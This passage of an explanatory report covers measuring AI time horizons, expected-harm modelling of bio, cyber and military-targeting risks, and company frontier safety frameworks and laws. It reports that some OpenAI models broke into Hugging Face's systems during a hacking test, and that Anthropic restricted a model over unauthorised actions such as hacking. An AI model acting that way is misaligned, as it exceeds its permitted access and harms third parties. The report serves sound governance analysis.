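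This matters little for the strongest models in Nguyen and Fithian's data. The changes were largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The chart therefore tracks relative ability well even where the horizons in minutes are misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the regular relation between task length and difficulty to continue for tasks longer than a day. If difficulty did not rise between 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement in a model would greatly lengthen its horizon, and if difficulty rose steeply there, real progress would hardly change the horizon.

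Errors in the human times are a separate problem, because METR treats each time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

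The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, METR might have given its harder tasks to stronger participants, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

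If a measured horizon of 27 hours is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The same error looks small in calendar time because, if horizons double every 3.6 months, it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

### Horizons on work inside companies

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR's studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

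*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, estimates how much longer models' time horizons are on METR's test than on real work. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their models perform in use inside the companies. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam then estimated the same models' horizons on METR's test by extrapolating from their scores on Epoch AI's index. The results were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long as on real work. Faisal adds that the gap has about tripled since June.

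One of the three objections Naam answers is that Epoch AI's index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This objection somewhat weakens his largest ratios. He calculates that the best models' extrapolated 80% horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 to 177 times the companies' figures. Kinniment and colleagues later measured about the same number of hours, but at 50% success. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. The gap would then be 27 to 36 times, which is still very large.

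Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Its model leads Epoch AI's index, but Naam says Anthropic has not released comparable figures, so outsiders cannot check. Since he compares OpenAI's and Google's models with estimates for those same models, a lead for Anthropic would not explain the gap for either company.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. Employees sometimes ask for something no one could do, or describe a task too poorly for anyone to complete it. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are impossible for one of these reasons. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed on 94% of the feasible ones. For the model in the worked example, this lowers the 80% horizon from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes. The 50% horizon falls proportionally much less, from 16 hours to about 10.6. If more than a fifth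 of requests were impossible, no model would have an 80% horizon. Naam's choice of the 80% level therefore makes his ratios very sensitive to impossible requests.

A constant share of impossible requests could not explain why the gap has grown, though, because it lowers every model's horizon by the same factor. The share could have risen if staff hand over more ambitious work as models improve. Models may also be improving faster on clean tasks than on messy ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

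Other evidence also suggests that much of the gap is real. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also fell short on the tasks requiring judgement that METR added in November. Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. This evidence doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong, but it would be a mistake to treat a horizon on well-specified software tasks as a horizon on whatever a company needs done.

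### Which safety decisions can use it?

The trend in time horizons is the best-supported part of the measure, and it can help developers decide how often to test. At the current rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, so a developer that tests for autonomous software abilities every six months should expect horizons to roughly triple between tests. A safeguard that takes a year to build has to work for models with horizons ten times as long as today's.

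Short horizons can also help rule out some dangers. Since METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, a model that usually fails at its one-day software tasks is unlikely to complete a month-long software project alone in a real company. For several years this was a reasonable argument that models could not yet do much damage by acting on their own. The argument weakens as models solve the longest tasks, because a test that a model nearly always passes cannot show the upper limit of its abilities.

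The appropriate success rate depends on the decision. A company that wants to let an agent change a payment system without review needs a success rate of about 99.9%, and no published horizon uses a rate that high. For someone attempting a cyberattack, one success in ten may be enough. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) makes a similar point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative. In the worked example, the 10% horizon is about 200 hours, more than 12 times the 50% horizon. A model that fails at a task once often fails at it every time, so an attacker could not count on one success in ten attempts at the same target, but could move on to other targets.

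A model's time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about its dangers in other domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some domains the measure is barely useful, because the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak link between human time and AI difficulty for video understanding and for a broad range of ordinary jobs. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in biology therefore needs a biology test. A horizon also measures what a model can do when it attempts a task, so it is no evidence about whether the model will follow its instructions.

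Even within software, a horizon of 27 hours does not show that projects of several months are out of reach. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra suspects that most very long software projects are partly like this, because teams break them into pieces that take a few weeks or less. If some AI agents could divide up a project and others could do the pieces, together they might complete projects far longer than any single agent's horizon. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that written task descriptions do not capture, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team of people would need, which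 would count only the part of the work that cannot be split up.

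## Which domains matter most for harm?

Time horizons and Epoch AI's index don't measure what people could do with an AI system's abilities. The best chess programs play far better than any human, but cheating in tournaments is about the worst use anyone has found for them. A model that knew only as much virology as a good graduate student would be well below the best specialists, but it might still help someone with no training make a dangerous pathogen.

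### Criteria for choosing a domain

Severity is how much harm a single successful attempt could do. A stolen password may cost its owner a few hundred dollars, while a released pathogen could kill millions of people. Reversibility is whether anyone can stop or repair the harm afterwards. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread.

The more a shortage of skilled people currently limits harm in a domain, the more that domain matters. An AI system adds little risk if it only matches what almost anyone can already do. It removes a barrier when it spreads a harmful skill that only a few thousand people have, nearly all of whom have no wish to use it. A lack of materials, equipment or money may also limit harm, and advice alone does less to overcome that.

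An AI system's skill is usually much easier to copy than a person's. A human expert takes years to train and can work on only a few things at once, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can do the same. Copies are less useful for tasks where each attempt also requires physical resources, such as a laboratory or a missile.

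Defenders may gain as much as attackers. With a program that finds software flaws, a company can check its own code before criminals do. Defence is harder in biology, where a disease can spread around the world before anyone has made and distributed a vaccine.

### The expected-harm model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine several of these considerations in one formula. They divide a danger into pathways, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, and estimate the yearly harm from each as

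E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. They do this once for a world with the AI system and once for a world without it, and add up the differences across all pathways:

ΔE[H] = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀).

The subscript 1 stands for the world with AI and 0 for the world without it. Because of the subtraction, harm that would have happened anyway does not count against the model.

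An invented example shows how the terms interact.

| | Low-skill attackers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 20 |
| Success rate without AI | 1% | 50% |
| Success rate with AI | 2% | 60% |
| Extra successes | 100 | 2 |
| Harm per success | 1 unit | 100 units |
| Extra harm | 100 units | 200 units |

In this example, helping experts does twice as much harm as helping novices, although it adds only two successes. The two effects would be equal if an expert's success were 50 times as harmful as a novice's. Helping novices would do more harm than helping experts if AI also encouraged more low-skill people to try. With 20,000 low-skill attempts and a 2% success rate, 400 would succeed instead of 100, adding 300 units of harm. A developer that tests only how much a model helps novices, or only how much it helps experts, could therefore miss the larger effect.

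Serious attacks usually have several stages, all of which have to succeed. Anterola and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the stages, each conditional on success in the earlier ones. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, then a 10% chance of getting the materials, and then a 2% chance of turning them into a working weapon. The overall chance is 0.1%. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would double that chance, while one that raised the last probability from 2% to 20% would multiply it by ten. If there are two independent ways to get the materials, each with a 10% chance, the chance for that stage is 19%, so looking at only one route understates the danger.

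Harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's public interface. The factor is lower if the developer vets users. It can be above 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

The formula has no separate term for reversibility. A thousand losses of $1 million count the same as one loss of $1 billion, even if a society could recover from the first but not the second. One alternative is to rule out some outcomes regardless of their expected harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach partly to the agreements on chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit the weapons instead of trying to manage the risk.

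### Applying the criteria

The ratings below are rough, and specialists would dispute some of them.

| Domain | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | Does scarce skill limit it now? | Are copies of the skill useful? | Do defenders gain as much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Millions of deaths | No | Yes, as do materials | For advice, less for laboratory work | Probably not |
| Chemical weapons | Thousands of deaths | No | Yes, as do materials | For advice, less for production | Unclear |
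| Cyber attack | Failure of hospitals, power or payments | Often, at a cost | Yes for hard targets, little for phishing | Very | Possibly, if they fix flaws quickly |
| Automated AI research | Dangerous abilities arriving before defences | Hard to reverse | Yes | Very, within limits on computing power | Unclear |
| Persuasion | Distorted elections, mass deception | Partly | Only a little | Very | Partly |
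| Military targeting | Mass civilian deaths | No | Partly, through analysts' time | Only with sensors and weapons | Unclear |

The main AI companies track biology, cyber attack and automated AI research, and usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that companies focus on these weapons and on advanced cyber attacks because the harms are severe and safeguards may take a lot of money and time to prepare before a model's release.

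Biology does badly on nearly every criterion, but its expected harm is also the hardest to calculate. Anterola and colleagues treat the modern rate of successful sophisticated attacks as effectively zero. Because nobody has observed how often a complete attack would succeed, and any number of casualties is hypothetical, they describe the stages of an attack without estimating the expected deaths. Information is the main barrier to planning, while obtaining, preparing and spreading an agent also require materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues warn that biological design tools and automated laboratories are already lowering the barriers to these later stages. Chemical weapons also need scarce skill and materials, but a chemical does not reproduce, so the harm depends more on how much the attacker can make.

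There is far more data on cyber attacks, and copying makes a bigger difference, since copies of an agent that can break into one network can try thousands of others. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion to that. About 73% of the increase comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, most of which do little damage individually. The estimate excludes the benefits of AI to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added low-skill harm, the total increase would fall to about $31 billion.

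Automated AI research is a concern even if it harms no one directly, because it could speed up progress in every other domain and leave defenders less time to prepare. It could also produce models that are harder for people to understand and control. Since there is no precedent for estimating attempts or success rates, Anterola and colleagues propose tracking the overall rate of AI progress instead.

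Persuasion is a less clear case. Messages are cheap to produce in large numbers, and a close election can have lasting effects. But persuasive people are not especially scarce, rival campaigns can use the same models, and it is very hard to tell how much messages changed a result. These factors make it hard for a developer to set a threshold, but they don't show that the harm is small. In the three domains that companies chose, the harm could be very severe, AI could plausibly supply scarce skills, and developers can reduce the risk by restricting access or securing the model.

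### Military targeting

In military targeting, an AI system can affect how many people die without surpassing people at the underlying judgement. Palantir's Maven Smart System, made for the US military, combines radar signals, images, communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also suggests which unit should strike a target and how. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times show that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Maven may have improved since, but its main advantage is speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first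 24 hours of the war with Iran.

Greater speed raises the number of attempts in the expected-harm model. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong place, 100 strikes produce one error and 1,000 produce ten. Even if the software halved the error rate, 1,000 strikes would still produce five. Reviewers with less time for each target may also miss more mistakes.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same numbers and said that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school site was originally part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base. The New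 York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The US government had not directly accepted blame by early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October.

Most of what the public knows about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven then included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. CNN's sources blamed a decision to ignore repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence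 warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Semafor's sources take the view in its headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

These accounts are compatible, since an outdated record could mislead both software and staff. They do not show whether the strike would have happened without Maven, which is the comparison the expected-harm model requires. A slower process might have given someone time to notice the school, or planners might have chosen the same building from the same record. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. The Minab strike was a terrible failure of a targeting process that included AI, but public evidence does not show how much AI contributed.

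Evidence from earlier wars is also limited. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of the system in Somalia reduced civilian harm, but the US has kept secret which strikes used it. AI might also prevent some errors. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

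Military targeting is not among the three domains that the main companies track, probably because they mostly design their policies to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists and to keep the models under control. Vetting users does not prevent a mistaken strike by a military that is an authorised customer.

### The case for wider lists

The expected-harm model can also support adding domains in which each incident is small but the total harm is large. Fraud is the clearest example. Of the $500 billion baseline, Anterola and colleagues attribute $85 billion to social engineering, which includes scams where a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. They also note that the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint.

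AI companions could harm many people even if serious harm is rare. If 100 million people used them and one in 10,000 came to serious harm each year as a result, that would be 10,000 people a year. The system would need no rare skill beyond holding a conversation that people want to continue. In critical services such as hospitals, power grids and banks, the danger may come from users overestimating what a system can do. If many of these services rely on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once.

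The best argument for a short list is that society can often learn from small, frequent harms. Complaints and accident records reveal a problem while there is still time to change the product or the law, but the first warning of an engineered pandemic might be the pandemic itself. Consumer protection and product safety rules are a reasonable way to deal with fraud and companionship, provided that someone enforces them. Leaving a domain off a company's list does not mean the domain is safe. Jackson and colleagues limit their study to cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction and parts of loss of control, but note that some of their questions about method may also apply to job losses and algorithmic bias.

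### How much do the guesses matter?

Expected-harm estimates may look more scientific than they are. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of disaster per flight hour because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have less such data and a weaker understanding of how their systems fail. Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on the best methods for modelling AI risk.

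Anterola and colleagues say that their inputs are their own estimates. Their $500 billion baseline has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose each pathway's number of attempts, success rate and losses so that the total would match this baseline, and they have no source for how much user vetting reduces harm.

They reply that their proposed trigger for extra cyber safeguards depends on whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model had done before 2026, and not on the dollar figures. They also limit their strong claims to models the public can access. For those models, the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year at every baseline value in their range. They take the $1 billion figure from California law, but acknowledge that the law applies it to a single incident, while they apply it to a year's total.

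The first part of the reply defends the trigger, but it implies that the trigger's justification doesn't come from the model. The second part is fairly strong. With the central baseline, the $68 billion estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to fall below $1 billion. But the margin shrinks if several assumptions fail together. With the lowest baseline, and with defensive AI cancelling all the added low-skill harm, the estimate drops to about $3.7 billion, and the other guesses would need to be too high by a factor of only about four.

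Writing the guesses down is still useful because critics can say whether they dispute the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm per success, and researchers can try to measure that input. This works better for cyber attacks, where incident data can correct a bad estimate, than for biological attacks, where experts can refine their judgements but have almost no attacks to check them against. Researchers therefore cannot yet use the model to determine which of the two domains is more dangerous.

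## How do company policies and laws set capability thresholds?

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the steps the developer will take when a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many companies promised to write one. Anterola and colleagues cite a catalogue by METR of 12 such policies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. The policies began as voluntary promises, but the European Union and California now base legal duties on them.

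### How a framework works

A framework starts with a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Nobody can safely test for the whole ability, so developers use easier tests that should give earlier warning. If a model fails an easy test, the developer can rule out the dangerous ability, but a pass means only that the developer can no longer rule it out.

The warning has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level, measured in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. With a test at every fourfold increase, a model just below the warning level at one test would reach about two thirds of the dangerous level by the next. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing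 was too immature to support a precise figure.

Someone then has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision and report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels. The company may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

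In August 2026, OpenAI used the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

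The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, but it was not the only cause of the delays. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after other models, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

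### Computing power, capability, uplift and risk

A threshold on computing power is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers can calculate this before training starts, which makes it convenient for deciding which models need a closer look. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same computing power.

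Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, and uplift thresholds how much it helps people. A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, accounting for safeguards and who can use the model. For example, a developer might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people.

A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold. For example, a model that can automate attacks on well-defended networks has crossed a capability threshold, but it may add little risk if only vetted defenders can use it.

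An uplift threshold also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose a novice's chance of completing a task is 10% without AI, and three successive models raise it to 20%, 30% and 40%. Each model adds only ten percentage points over its predecessor, but the third adds 30 over having no AI. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

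### What the companies' thresholds say

The table lists the biology and cyber attack thresholds from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology thresholds also cover chemical weapons. A "zero-day exploit" is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Company and level | Biology | Cyber attack |
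|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | No threshold |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development | No threshold |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
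| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | Makes zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe expected harm |

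None of these thresholds requires a model to beat a measured human baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, meaning ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, comes closest. A model reaches it if a well-funded team, with support from recent PhDs, could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. No one could responsibly test this directly, because a team with the model and a team with the specialist would each have to try to build a working weapon.

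The thresholds for novices depend instead on what the user can do with the model's help. "Without human intervention" is a condition on autonomy, not skill. A model that needs a person to approve each step would not meet it, even if it found flaws that no specialist could. OpenAI's High level for cyber attack depends on whether the model removes whatever now limits the number of attacks, and does not mention people's skill either.

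Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyber attacks as a danger but left the exact threshold undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. The company still tests for cyber abilities, but its policy does not commit it to particular safeguards when those abilities reach a given level. It does have a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in AI research, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met this threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

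### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use computing power to decide which models to cover.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | Due on January 1, 2027 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
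| Numerical harm level | None | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The model in the example above, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the European threshold but not the two American ones. In California and New York, the most extensive duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

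The EU Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories must all assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's own framework does not cover the last of these, because *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion to other policies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the European and Californian rules.

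California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers risks from models they use only inside the company, among others. They must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York sets a limit of 72 hours.

The American laws use harm levels to define a catastrophe, not to set capability thresholds, and leave each developer to work out which capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe. California's definition compares AI with people in one respect, because it covers "expert-level assistance" in making weapons of mass destruction. It also covers cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The EU Act compares models with each other. Its "high-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve, regardless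 of what people can do.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

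The frameworks did especially badly on stating how much risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

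These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how well they would work, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which added regular public reports on risk but weakened its promise to stop. The criteria may also suit mature industries better than a young one, although the 54% figure partly eases that concern.

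### Are the thresholds too vague?

OpenAI's decision on Astra shows how much applying a threshold depends on interpretation. The threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems. The expert tests that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system, and Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI appears to have interpreted "many" cautiously. A company in more of a hurry could have made the opposite decision on the same evidence and still complied with the wording of its policy.

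The wording on safeguards is even looser. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it does not state how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections may catch some of the remaining 8.5%, but the framework does not set a maximum failure rate for release.

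Anthropic argues that precise rules go out of date. It found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid", and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge them. Numerical thresholds also require judgement. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI progress includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and the company had to clarify what that meant in April 2026 and again in July.

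This is a good argument against long lists of required safeguards. It is a weaker defence of not stating an acceptable level of risk, because a company can state one and still change how it measures risk. SB 53 adds to the problem. Under it, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation, so developers have a reason to promise less or promise it more vaguely.

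### Do companies move the thresholds?

Companies have often revised their policies as models approached the thresholds. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual skill or access. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the dangers the standard addresses came mostly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and very little from the few employees able to steal the model.

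The February 2026 rewrite was a much larger change. Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI announced plans to change its own framework while it was still assessing Astra, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August.

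Some revisions are hard to avoid, because a threshold written in 2023 may describe a danger badly and because testing has sometimes taught Anthropic something new. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest models without waiting for them to cross the threshold. Revising a threshold also did not always let the company avoid it. In July 2026, Anthropic made its threshold for AI progress harder to reach by specifying that it would not count as met if overall progress were steady or slowing, but four months later the company declared it met.

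Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement from a retreat unless companies record and explain each change. Anthropic publishes a change log and marked-up versions, which show that the February change did more than correct a measurement. It also changed the company's obligations to the public once a model became dangerous. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, still concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

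### What if competitors do not follow?

Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that the world may become less safe if one careful developer stops while others continue. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Google DeepMind similarly says its framework will protect society only if other developers offer comparable protection. OpenAI's framework considers "marginal" risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already create.

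Reasoning from marginal risk can go badly wrong when every developer does it. If ten equally capable models are available without safeguards, withdrawing one hardly changes what an attacker can do, so each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds almost no risk, even though the ten together create all of it. Anthropic has partly guarded against this by requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, and by promising to report absolute risk too.

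Anthropic has also committed to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a model that meets its threshold for automated research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless, when pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but at its own discretion.

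Anthropic has sometimes used that discretion. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in releasing a new model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited employees' use of the model because of the risk of misuse and unauthorised actions such as hacking. Amodei hopes the example will put pressure on other companies, and he also wants a law allowing a federal body to require pauses in training. So a company without a cyber threshold has still held back a model partly over hacking, to its own disadvantage. This is evidence that companies do not always give in to competitive pressure, though a delay of a few weeks is a much easier test than an open-ended halt.

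On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Such limits would require an agreed way to compare AI systems with people, and existing human baselines are too weak for that.

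Anterola and colleagues more modestly propose a common minimum for each threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds, and outsiders could check whether a model had reached the minimum. Agreement looks feasible for the lower cyber level, because OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues think one measure of the rate of progress could cover the wording of all three companies' thresholds.

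A common minimum would reduce the advantage of weak rules, but only among developers that accept it or are subject to a regulator that can audit and penalize them. Setting that minimum also requires evidence. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number, even though all three companies already have a biology threshold.

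## How do AI systems compare with biologists, and how much do they help novices?

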